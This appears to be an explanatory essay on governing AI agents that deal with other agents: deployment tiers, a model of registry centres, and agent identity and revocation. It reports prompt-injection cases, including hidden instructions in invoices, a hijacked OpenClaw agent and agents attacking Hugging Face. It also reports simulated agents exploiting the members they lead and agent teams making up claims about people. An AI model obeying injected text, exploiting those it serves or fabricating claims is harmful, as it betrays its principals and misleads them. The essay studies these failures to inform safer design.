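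Agents are often poor at spotting deception. In a version of Werewolf, a game in which hidden traitors mislead the other players, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, whereas the two sides have roughly even chances when competent people play. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. An adversary may also pose as many agents at once, and no issuer can give every agent a credential.

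Harm can spread between agents that never interact, because many may rely on the same public tool, such as a translation service. An attacker who alters that tool can send hidden instructions to all of them. Agents also increasingly write these tools. Research from the UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of the tool servers it studied in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. AI authorship doesn't make a tool unsafe, but there may be no person who reviews it or withdraws it when something goes wrong.

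A company can stay out of open environments. For companies that enter them, Reid and colleagues describe two options that lead to very different agents.

The company can restrict the agent to a narrow task, with few tools, a fixed procedure and answers drawn from approved documents. Reid and colleagues place Buddy, the customer-service agent of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, in this category. A stranger's agent can talk to such an agent but cannot persuade it to use a power it lacks. But the company gives up most of the flexibility that makes agents useful, because a narrow agent cannot find an unusual solution or complete a task its designers did not foresee.

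The other option is to keep a general-purpose agent and have it join voluntary standards. The agent needs to connect to infrastructure that supports those standards, find other agents that use them and verify that those agents comply. Much of this infrastructure is still immature. The company keeps the flexibility of a general-purpose agent but now depends on registries and other services that it does not control. It also has to refuse agents outside the standards or deal with them without the protections the standards provide.

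Government advice mostly favours restricting AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published joint guidance in May with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend using agents mainly for low-risk tasks, denying them broad access to sensitive data and introducing them in stages.

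Organisations can combine the two options to some extent. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises Australian organisations both to limit what an agent can access internally and to configure it to use agreed standards. Checking credentials hinders a narrow agent very little. However, a company that gives an agent wide freedom to act among unfamiliar parties cannot predict everything it might do.

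### A procedure for deciding where to deploy

Reid and colleagues intend companies to use the tiers to decide whether to deploy an agent and which controls it needs. The decision has three steps:

1. Find the weakest link that the agent can reach.
2. Identify the controls that now depend on others.
3. Deploy the agent, restrict it or withdraw it.

A link is any channel through which one agent can affect another, including a shared file, a web page or an email. The company should list the links the agent's designers planned and any others the agent could open for itself, then check what rules bind whoever is at the other end of each. The link with the fewest common rules determines the tier.

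For every serious failure at that tier, the company then asks who could prevent it or limit the damage. The company can apply some controls itself, such as a spending limit or an employee's approval. Others need the cooperation of a marketplace, a standards body or the other party, so the company has to check that those controls exist and work. For instance, a contractual right to cancel offers little protection if the seller can ship the goods before anyone cancels.

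Deployment is reasonable if the remaining risk is acceptable, considering how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Errors are more acceptable in an agent that gives a library's opening hours than in one that moves money. If the risk is too high, the company can remove a channel, take away a tool or require approval for some actions, and then repeat the first two steps. It should withdraw the agent if it cannot reduce the risk enough, or if the restrictions leave the agent nothing useful to do.

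The answer can change after launch. A supplier may start using agents where people used to respond, or a marketplace may drop a safeguard. So the company needs to repeat the procedure whenever its agent's connections or their rules change.

### A claims agent in three settings

Reid and colleagues mention insurance claims at each tier, and extending their example shows how the procedure works. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to sort car-insurance claims and another to assess them, while employees approve payments. The sorting agent passes on a form with the claim number, policy number, date, amount and documents. If a field is empty, the assessing agent asks for the information instead of guessing. If both agents use the same model and tend to repeat each other's mistakes, the insurer can change one of them. The insurer owns every control, so it can deploy the system once the two agents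 pass tests together.

However, the greatest vulnerability may be outside the company. Customers supply the documents, and some use agents to write or submit them. A repair invoice could contain a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Such attacks are common on some sites. Riegler and Gautam found 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

The system is in the federated tier, with the insurer as mediator, when its documents come only from policyholders who log in and reliably follow the insurer's terms. Documents from anyone else put it in the open tier. The insurer can reduce the danger by having a separate agent, which cannot approve anything, read each document and fill in the fixed fields.

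Now suppose the assessing agent joins a marketplace where repair shops' agents bid for work. The least reliable participant is a shop that has accepted the marketplace's terms but wants the highest price it can get. The insurer can still require an employee to approve expensive repairs and keep each shop's bids hidden from the others. But only the marketplace can make every shop use the same definition of a completed repair, provide a cancellation period and watch for bids that rise together.

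If the marketplace does all this, the insurer can deploy the agent. Without a cancellation period, the agent can collect bids and leave an employee to accept one. If nobody monitors the bids, the insurer may need to withdraw, because it could overpay for years without seeing anything unusual in its own records.

In the third setting, the agent searches the open web for parts and repairers and accepts claims from anyone. No shared agreement defines a completed repair, and the insurer may not know who is making an offer. A restricted agent could compare published prices and turn documents into forms, but could not pay or send out customers' details. An agent that used voluntary standards could also book repairs with shops whose credentials it can verify, but it would have to ignore shops without credentials, perhaps including the cheapest.

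The restricted version is better for now because claims involve money and personal information, and the systems for checking strangers are immature. If the insurer cannot keep an agent that reads strangers' documents away from payments and private records, it should not connect that agent to the open web.

### How well the framework holds up

Reid and colleagues based the framework on published research and conversations with industry. They did not run the same agents in all three tiers to compare the results. The evidence also gets thinner towards the open tier. They acknowledge that agents taking over shared infrastructure is still a theoretical risk that nobody has observed at scale.

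Other researchers' experiments support parts of the framework. The market simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues supports the distinction between stating a rule and enforcing it. Paliskara and colleagues show that giving each user a separate agent can cause failures even on tasks the agents are able to do. But some of their teams began to outperform the single agent after the instructions changed, so dividing control doesn't always lead to worse results. The tiers are a more reliable guide to who has to act than to the level of danger.

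A single deployment can also span all three tiers. An insurer's agent might deal with a colleague's agent, a contracted repair shop and an unknown website within an hour. The insurer can classify each link separately, since classifying the whole deployment by its least controlled link would put nearly every useful agent in the open tier and make the label uninformative. It can then restrict what passes between links. For example, an agent that reads the open web could pass fixed fields to an internal agent, but no free text and no authority to act.

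Links can also appear while a system is running. Zenity Labs, a security research group, used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat channel and obey an attacker's bot. In July 2026 a cybersecurity test within OpenAI led its agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, later investigated the attack. OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An organisation that assigns a system to the singular tier therefore also has to block connections that would take its agents out of that tier, and test those barriers.

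The framework's other weakness is that Reid and colleagues write mainly from the viewpoint of organisations that deploy agents. They leave out dealings between two consumers' agents and cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. They also note that collusion between pricing agents usually benefits the companies that deploy them, at customers' expense. A company that considered only its own risks could therefore complete the whole procedure and see no reason to stop.

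A regulator can also use this analysis in reverse, starting with the people who suffer a harm and looking for an institution that could prevent it. This works because Reid and colleagues state who can apply each control. The regulator also needs separate measurements for each group of people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* reports a road experiment in which groups that mixed people and agents had lower costs than groups of agents alone. But when agents made up a large share of a mixed group, they had higher costs than the people. An average across the group would have hidden the loss to anyone who had delegated the journey to an agent.

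The law also counts for little under the test of common governance. Two strangers' agents may share no agreement or registry, but their principals may still be subject to the same courts. Shared courts help only if the injured party can identify the other principal and can wait for a court to act, so they do not replace controls on the agent itself.

Reid and colleagues use "polycentric" mainly for open environments, but in the wider sense a federation can also be part of a polycentric system. A marketplace may write all the rules for the agents that trade on it, but it still depends on payment networks, credential issuers and courts it does not control.

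## Deciding how much authority one governance centre should hold

When several institutions can do the same job, as marketplaces or issuers of agent credentials can, designers have to decide whether one should serve everyone or several should compete. If several compete, a seller that dislikes one marketplace can move to another. Designers do not face this choice between institutions that do different jobs. A marketplace, for example, cannot replace the courts and payment networks it relies on.

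In a mathematical model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a larger centre is cheaper for each member but has less to lose when it mistreats one of them. Under some conditions, these effects rule out both very small centres and a single large one.

### The smallest group worth joining

Suppose 30 businesses each need a registry to vouch for their agents. A business can run its own registry, or it can join a group in which one member acts as the centre and makes the decisions. The model uses six quantities:

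| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Cost of running one registry for one round | 1 |
| ℓ | A member's loss per round from giving up direct control | 3/5 |
| d | The centre's gain, and the member's loss, per round of exploitation | 2/5 |
| δ | Chance that the arrangement continues after each round | 0.99 |
| L | Number of rounds before members can leave | 5 |
| α | Chance that exploitation makes the member leave | 1 |

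A registry costs the same to run however many members it has, and they share the cost equally. In a group of m businesses, including the centre, each pays κ/m. Every member except the centre also bears the loss ℓ. Since a business on its own pays κ, joining is worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ is no more than κ. Rearranging gives the minimum size:

smallest group = κ / (κ − ℓ), rounded up, and at least 2

With the example's values, an ordinary member of a pair has a cost of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is higher than the cost of 1 for staying independent. In a group of three the cost is 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining. The cost keeps falling as the group grows, to 0.63 with all 30 businesses, so a single registry would be best if nobody abused authority.

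### The largest group that one departure can discipline

The centre can also exploit a member. For example, a registry might delay a member's credentials to favour a business that pays extra. The model simplifies exploitation to a transfer of d per round from the member to the centre. The member cannot leave until the L rounds are over.

Exploiting one member for the whole period brings the centre an expected gain of d(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). If the member then leaves for good, the centre's share of the running cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. The centre's expected loss is αδᴸκ/(m(m − 1)(1 − δ)), which allows for the chance that the member stays or that the arrangement ends first.

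Exploitation doesn't pay if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when:

m(m − 1) ≤ C, where C = ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

Solving for m gives the maximum size:

largest group = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2, rounded down

The limit exists because a departure raises the centre's cost by less in a larger group, while the gain from exploiting one member is the same. The centre's cost rises by a sixth of the registry's total cost when one of three members leaves, but by only a ninetieth when one of ten leaves.

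In the example, that gain is 1.96. The centre loses 2.26 when a member leaves a group of seven but 1.70 when one leaves a group of eight, so the maximum group size is seven. In a group of 30, the loss would be 0.11. The centre cannot avoid this limit by exploiting several members at once, because each departure makes the remaining members more valuable to it.

Groups above the maximum can still form and last, but the fear of losing one member no longer restrains the centre. Audits, courts or a damaged reputation might still restrain it.

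### How many centres thirty members need

If n members all have to belong to groups within these limits, the possible number of centres is:

n / largest group, rounded up ≤ number of centres ≤ n / smallest group, rounded down

For 30 members in groups of three to seven, this gives 5 to 10 centres. The result shows which arrangements could work, but it doesn't predict that members will form them.

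So far the example has assumed that every exploited member leaves. The range narrows as departures become less certain:

| Chance that exploitation leads to exit | Largest group | Possible number of centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | None |

If an exploited member has a 0.1 chance of leaving, a group small enough to keep its centre from exploiting members is too small to be worth joining. Adding more centres cannot solve this. The chance falls quickly in practice because a member must both notice the exploitation and act on it. If members notice half the time and leave half the time when they do, the chance is 0.25.

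How long members are locked in matters even more. If members could leave after every round, a group of 16 would be safe in the original example, and two centres could serve all 30 businesses. With a lock-in of 20 rounds, the largest safe group would be three. A regulator that cannot break up a dominant marketplace could therefore make it more accountable by shortening its contracts. Limiting what a centre can take has a similar effect. Halving d raises the maximum group size from seven to ten.

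These sizes come from illustrative values, so they aren't recommendations for real registries. A real centre's gain from exploitation would be hard to measure. The model also assumes that the cost per member never rises as a group grows, which leaves out congestion and the difficulty of managing a large organisation.

### Whether agents would leave

Members that use AI agents to choose between centres may be slow to switch. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly chose one of two peers to do a task. One peer was better, and the agent had 50 rounds to find out which. Over 30 runs, agents based on language models usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, even though in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that deliberately tries both options mostly settled on the better peer.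 The experiment tested how agents respond to poor performance, not exploitation, so they might react more strongly to an obvious overcharge.

Agents may also crowd into one centre before it has earned their trust. In the freight markets simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents had the same preferences, so they concentrated on the same carrier on the first day of every experiment. Offering them more carriers raised average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43. Limiting each carrier's capacity spread the work within days and gave some to newcomers without ratings. Telling the agents about those limits reduced concentration by 0.15 and doubled the shippers' gains. Capping membership may therefore keep centres small more effectively than offering more alternatives.

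People leave a platform more easily when they can keep using it alongside a rival. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) examines academics' move from Twitter, now called X, to Bluesky. They could use both at once, so they didn't have to wait for colleagues to move first. But by early 2025 only 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter accounts, and most were active on both. A seller that lists its goods on two marketplaces can likewise shift its business quickly, but if it leaves some business with the marketplace that mistreated it, that marketplace loses less than the model assumes.

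### Thirty agents choose their own centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then tested whether AI agents would form groups of the predicted size. They ran five matched pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent started as the centre of a group containing everyone. In the other, all the agents started out independent and could volunteer to lead. The software picked one volunteer at random, and the other agents decided whether to join its group.

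Each simulation lasted 20 epochs of five rounds each and used the values from the example. Members could not leave their centre during an epoch. When it ended, every exploited member had to leave (α = 1). Agents could then start a new centre, join an existing one or stay independent.

Each agent was instructed to maximise its own total payoff, and the instructions used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to an incentive to exploit others, but not how often they would exploit others if a principal had asked them to run a registry fairly.

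All ten simulations produced several centres at some point. The researchers classed an epoch as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members, and 117 of the 200 epochs met this test. But the test measures only size, so a group of five could count towards it even if its centre exploited every member. Agents also spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of this size. Some groups grew to 14 members before exploitation drove agents out and new groups formed.

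| | Everyone began under one centre | Everyone began independently |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The gains in the table are measured against the payoff from staying independent. Sharing costs made the agents better off in total, but the centres took almost all of the gain. In four of the five runs that began with everyone under one centre, ordinary members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent. In all five runs that began with everyone independent, ordinary members gained at least a little. When judging a system with many centres, it therefore matters who receives the savings as well as how many centres there are.

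With only five pairs, the differences between the two starting conditions could partly be due to chance. The thousands of decisions within the simulations don't solve this problem, because each one depended on earlier events in the same run. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore describe the results without claiming statistical significance.

The game also made competition unusually easy. An agent that volunteered could become a centre at once, whereas a company might need years to build a marketplace that sellers trust. Victims in the game also knew immediately that they had been exploited, while real exploitation takes many forms, some of them hard to detect. The simulations can show that many centres and widespread exploitation can coexist, but not how large a real marketplace could safely become.

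### A larger model exploited more often

To see whether another model would use the same authority differently, the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same situations, rules and history as Luna, but not Luna's decisions. Luna volunteered to lead in 97% of 4,551 situations and Sol in 99%.

Sol and Luna differed more once they were in charge. Across 1,988 situations where a centre could exploit its members, Sol started new exploitation in 41.8% and Luna in 31.8%. Both did so more often in groups larger than the limit of seven, as the model predicts. But even in groups of three to seven, where exploitation should not have benefited the centre, Sol exploited members in 31.5% of situations and Luna in 20.8%.

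Sol was not more exploitative on every measure. When Luna exploited a group, it targeted a larger share of the available members than Sol did (82% against 74%). Sol also often added victims in the second to fourth rounds of an epoch, although starting in the first round would have brought in more.

The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the gap. The researchers used a statistical method to identify common themes in these explanations. In the 440 situations where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's mostly concerned the chance that other members would replace them. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. Sol's choices also never affected the simulations, so the results don't show how a population of Sol agents would have developed.

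### Why replacements weaken the threat of exit

Sol's explanations pointed to a real difference between the simulations and the theory. The formula for the maximum size assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations a centre could attract new members, and even its former victims could come back. Before each later choice of group, an agent that had left a centre had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin it.

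Quickly replacing a member who leaves removes most of the centre's punishment for exploiting that member. In a group of seven, the centre loses 2.26 if the member is never replaced, but only 0.11 if a replacement arrives after one epoch, while exploitation still brings in 1.96. Even in a group of three, the loss with a replacement after one epoch would be only 0.78. With replacement this quick, no group worth joining would be safe from exploitation, even though every exploited member leaves.

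Secrecy made it easier for a centre to replace the members it drove out. Each agent knew only how its own centres had treated it, so a newcomer could not tell an honest centre from one that had just driven out half its members. A marketplace with a steady supply of new sellers may be in a similar position, particularly if it settles complaints confidentially.

Publishing well-founded complaints could help by discouraging newcomers, though the simulations did not test this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed one group containing everyone when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more groups, which were much smaller.

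### Leaving together

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem with the rulers of trading cities. A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants, but could later profit by seizing their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds made such promises credible. Greif later expanded the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

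When trade was small, a ruler had reason to value each merchant's future taxes. Once trade had grown, the taxes of one more merchant were worth almost nothing, so one merchant's refusal to return did not deter the ruler. A threat by all the merchants to stay away was a much stronger deterrent. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders, from 5% to 10%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the increase.

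Such boycotts are hard to maintain. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who has a reason to offer good terms to anyone who breaks the boycott. The chapter argues that guilds solved this by punishing members who broke it. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) offer another explanation in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*. In their model, guilds removed individual merchants' incentive to break the boycott by demanding compensation for the injured merchants.

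This idea considerably changes the answer for the registries. Suppose all the members leave permanently if the centre exploits any of them. The centre must then pay the whole running cost itself. With the values in the example, even exploiting every member at once would be unprofitable in groups of up to 48. A single registry for all 30 businesses could therefore be accountable if they could agree on what counts as exploitation and would all carry out the threat to leave.

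An association of businesses could try to organise a boycott of a marketplace or credential issuer. But it would need some power over its members, which it could use to restrict competition. Historians have also interpreted merchant guilds as monopolies. The association's members would have to decide who could overrule it before giving it the power to order a boycott.

### Rival centres that make the same decision

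Several centres are of little use to a member if they all behave the same way. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, where authority is spread across several centres, from behavioural diversity, where those centres make different decisions in comparable situations. Ten registries with different owners are structurally polycentric, but they may lack behavioural diversity if they all use the same language model to screen applicants.

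*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) addresses cases such as a loan applicant who can try several banks. If the banks rely on one model, a mistake at the first is likely to recur at the others, and the same people may be rejected everywhere. The same problem weakens the threat of exit among registries, because a business has little reason to leave an unfair registry if it expects the same treatment from the next one.

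How much independence a group of models provides can be estimated from how often they make mistakes together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use this formula, where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

effective number of independent agents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents count as ten if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but as only one if their errors always coincide (ρ = 1). In a test with true-or-false choices, the correlation between the errors of copies of one model was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies gave almost the same result. Across different model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, so ten agents were worth about 2.2.

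Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also reduced the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44. A common training method, in which developers train models to produce the kinds of answers people prefer, made the models' errors more alike.

These models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the questions were designed around popular misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more common, so the exact numbers may not apply to registries or marketplaces. But they show why extra centres that run on the same model may add few independent judgments. This is a problem for members seeking an alternative and for any system that requires several centres to approve the same action.

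Counting suppliers isn't a reliable test either, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends examining how the models behave instead of relying on the number of providers or model families. A regulator could do this by sending the same test applications to rival registries and comparing their decisions.

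The regulator would still have to decide how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. Under a common definition, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them. If some questions are hard for every model, unrelated models may agree even more often.

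Sol and Luna made the same choice about whether to exploit members in 66% of situations. By the same calculation, unrelated choices would have matched in about 53%, given how often each model exploited members. The two models therefore behaved somewhat alike, but switching models could still change how a member was treated. The experiment did not test whether several centres running on one model would make the same decisions at the same time.

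### The cost of having nobody coordinate

Dividing authority can also make a group less effective even when nobody exploits anyone. Paliskara and colleagues found this when they compared one shared agent with a separate agent for each user. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

In the software-release setting, four users each wanted a correction included before a deadline, but there was time for only some of the corrections. With Claude Opus 5, a shared agent achieved 92% of the best possible value, compared with 81% for separate agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 93% and 78%. The shared agent almost always processed the most valuable corrections first, which the separate agents rarely did.

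Another setting involved group food orders and bookings in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as the team did. In most team runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that conflicted with the request. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also included a made-up claim about someone.

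These results do not show that one marketplace or registry would be better than several. The shared agent had no interests of its own and could not profit at its users' expense, and its users could not leave for a rival. The separate agents each served one user, so they were closer to members of an institution than to competing institutions. The delegation model has the opposite limitation because its centres can exploit members but never interfere with each other or make mistakes in running their groups. A designer needs to consider both kinds of problem, and neither study measures them together.

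The remedies are more useful for deciding which powers to centralise. In the food and booking setting, other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message in its working context before acting in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with several changes. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order worked no better than rerunning the cases unchanged. When the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when rerun unchanged.

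Teams in the software-release setting also needed less central authority than the first results suggested. With a lead agent, a shared priority list and a decision to drop the last correction, they reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the single shared agent did. Opus 5 teams did about as well with only the priority list.

In both settings, a narrow common rule fixed much of the problem while each user kept a separate agent. Rival marketplaces could similarly agree that an agent must read any pending cancellation or change to its spending limit before closing a deal. They would not need to merge or give one marketplace control over fees, membership and disputes.

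## Identifying agents and agreeing on common protocols

Rival marketplaces can enforce a common rule only if they can tell whose agent they are dealing with. Often they cannot, because many agents log in with their users' accounts. The records then show a purchase by the user, and nobody can tell later whether a person or an agent made it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which an agent proves both who it is and whom it acts for. South wrote the paper with many contributors for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards.

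Only 21.9% of organisations give AI agents their own identities, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

### How a stranger's system can verify an agent

Consider again the Irish shopper whose agent buys a coat in Canada, and suppose that the merchant has never dealt with the shopper or the agent. Verification takes four steps:

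1. An issuer vouches for the principal. The shopper's bank has already checked a passport, so it can sign a statement that the shopper is a real customer. The bank controls this step.
2. The principal delegates limited authority. The shopper lets the agent place clothing orders of up to €200 until Friday. An authorisation server records this and issues a token, a short-lived credential that names both the shopper and the agent. The shopper chooses the limits, but whoever runs the server, such as the bank or the AI company, decides which kinds of limit are available.
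3. The agent presents the token to the merchant. The AI company controls this step, because it runs the agent and stores the agent's secret keys.
4. The merchant checks who signed the token, whether it covers this order and whether it is still valid. The merchant decides whether to accept the order but depends on the issuer to learn of a revocation.

Digital signatures let parties who don't know each other check an agent's delegation without contacting the issuer. The issuer signs the delegation with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changed an amount in the delegation from €200 to €2,000, the check would fail. The delegation usually relies on OAuth, the standard used when you allow an app to read your calendar.

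Because the token names the shopper and the agent separately, the merchant can ban a faulty agent and keep the customer. The merchant's records also show who authorised an order and which agent placed it. But anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. For bank transfers and other actions that are hard to undo, South recommends a stricter set of rules called FAPI, which ties each token to a key that only the rightful holder has.

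A valid credential does not make an agent reliable. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hidden instruction can redirect an agent without changing its credentials. The merchant would then see a genuine, authorized agent placing an order that its principal did not want. The limits in the token are the main protection in that case, so the principal should set them tightly enough that even the worst use they allow would be bearable.

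Asking a person to approve every action would not work either. South describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Its user would soon approve requests without reading them. South prefers limits that software enforces, with a prompt on the user's phone only for unusual requests. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that even these prompts can keep pace with autonomous agents. The number of prompts depends on how many requests count as unusual. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, flagging 1% gives its user ten prompts, which is tolerable, but flagging 10% gives a hundred.

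### Passing authority from one agent to another

The shopping agent might ask another company's agent to arrange delivery. The delivery agent needs authority to spend perhaps €15 on shipping, but not to buy coats.

South compares two ways to pass on only that much authority. In a central arrangement, the shopping agent requests a weaker token from an authorisation server and gives it to the delivery agent. The server can track and cancel each handover, but every handover has to wait for it. In a decentralised arrangement, the shopping agent adds restrictions to a copy of its own token and passes it on without contacting anyone. The Macaroon and Biscuit token formats allow this and prevent the delivery agent from removing the restrictions, but the issuer may not know that the second token exists.

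The courier at the end of the chain has to verify every handover back to the shopper, including those between companies that use different identity systems. OAuth handles one handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that covers several. A merchant that receives an order from the fourth agent in a chain therefore has to trust the third agent's operator or refuse the order. Until such a standard is in use, merchants could reasonably refuse expensive orders that involve more than one handover.

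Agents that serve several people at once raise a different problem, because those people may not have the same permissions. South imagines a chief financial officer who lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary records because the officer can, so it might reveal them to everyone in the channel. It should use only the permissions that all the members share. But OAuth deals with one person's permissions at a time, and no popular protocol works out which permissions a group shares.

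### The cost of fast revocation

A principal may need to withdraw authority quickly, for example after someone steals an agent's key. The simplest method is to issue credentials that expire soon and then refuse to renew them. Suppose one issuer serves 10,000 agents around the clock:

| Each credential lasts | Credentials issued per day | Longest exposure after a withdrawal | Agents locked out if the issuer fails for ten minutes |
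|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 24 hours | About 70 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 1 hour | About 1,700 |
| 5 minutes | 2.88 million | 5 minutes | All 10,000 |

These illustrative figures assume that the agents renew at evenly spaced times and only when a credential expires.

The extra work is manageable, since 2.88 million credentials a day is only about 33 a second. The greater drawback is dependence on the issuer. If the issuer failed for ten minutes, most agents would keep working with hourly renewal, but all would stop with five-minute renewal. Merchants could also check each order with the issuer. This would reduce the exposure to almost nothing, but even a brief failure would then block every order, and the issuer would learn where each shopper buys things.

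Issuers can also send a warning when they withdraw a credential. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises these warnings, so a credential that normally lasts a day can end within moments. But the warning helps only if the merchant has arranged to receive it and its software acts on it.

Another option is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. If a token allows three orders of up to €200, a thief can spend at most €600, even if the token is revoked late. South recommends such limits because expiry times alone do little to restrain fast agents. An agent that makes one request per second can make 3,600 requests before a one-hour credential expires.

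Revocation is hardest when agents have passed on tokens without contacting the issuer. If the shopper withdraws the shopping agent's authority, the delivery agent may still have a token that works, and South considers this problem largely unsolved. The damage is limited, however, because the delivery agent's token carries all the restrictions of the original token, including its expiry time.

Cancelling an agent's credentials leaves its registration in place, and someone who controls the agent could use that registration to obtain new credentials. A company that retires an agent, or finds that someone has taken it over, therefore has to delete the agent's registered identity and tell every partner to remove the agent from their access lists.

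### Why open environments lack a trusted issuer

A company or a federation can choose an issuer that all its systems accept. In an open environment, a merchant may never have heard of the institution that vouches for an agent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, ran into this problem early. It let any program register with a tool's server and receive an identifier automatically. This made it easy to connect programs and servers with no prior relationship, but South warns that it also created large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, describes alternatives that MCP's maintainers are working on. In one, the developer publishes the program's details at a web address, where the server can check them.

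Websites once had a similar difficulty. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real site, but certificates used to cost money and take effort to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in 2015, made them free and automatic. A website's software proves that it controls the web address, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate without human review. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that shopping through AI agents needs an equivalent of the browser padlock. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords.

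Let's Encrypt is a more encouraging precedent for cost than for trust. It could rely on browser makers, who already decided which issuers to accept and could drop one that signed false certificates. Nobody has that role for agents. A website certificate also proves only that someone controls an address, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid one. The coat merchant wants to know who will pay and whether that person authorised the order, and an automatic test of a web address cannot establish either.

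Some researchers propose removing the central issuer. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), for instance, would give agents decentralised identifiers, which they can prove are theirs without asking a central directory. No single directory would then control everyone's access, but somebody the merchant trusts would still have to vouch for the principal.

#### One party posing as many

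If credentials were free and automatic, one party could easily pose as many. By one count, Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 identifiable human owners, an average of about 88 each. Owning many agents can be honest, but it causes problems when a site treats each agent as a separate participant, as sites often do with votes, reviews and free trials. For example, if a marketplace lets each agent reserve two units of a scarce product, someone with 88 agents can reserve 176 units.

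Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a possible solution from a workshop they held in August with 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. An agent's principal would register with an independent registry, and the registry would give the agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but the registry could trace it to a legally responsible person or company. A merchant could ignore the identifier for a small sale, confirm that it exists for a larger one, or ask for the agent's profile before a risky one. The profile would list the agent's model, provider, principal and permissions. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

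This design would make harm easier to trace, but it would stop one owner from posing as many only if marketplaces could tell which agents belonged to the same owner. If all of an owner's agents showed a marketplace the same identifier, the marketplace could apply one limit to the whole group. If each agent had its own identifier, the marketplace would have to ask the registry whether two agents share an owner. If the registry answered such questions freely, companies could compile a record of everything a person's agents do.

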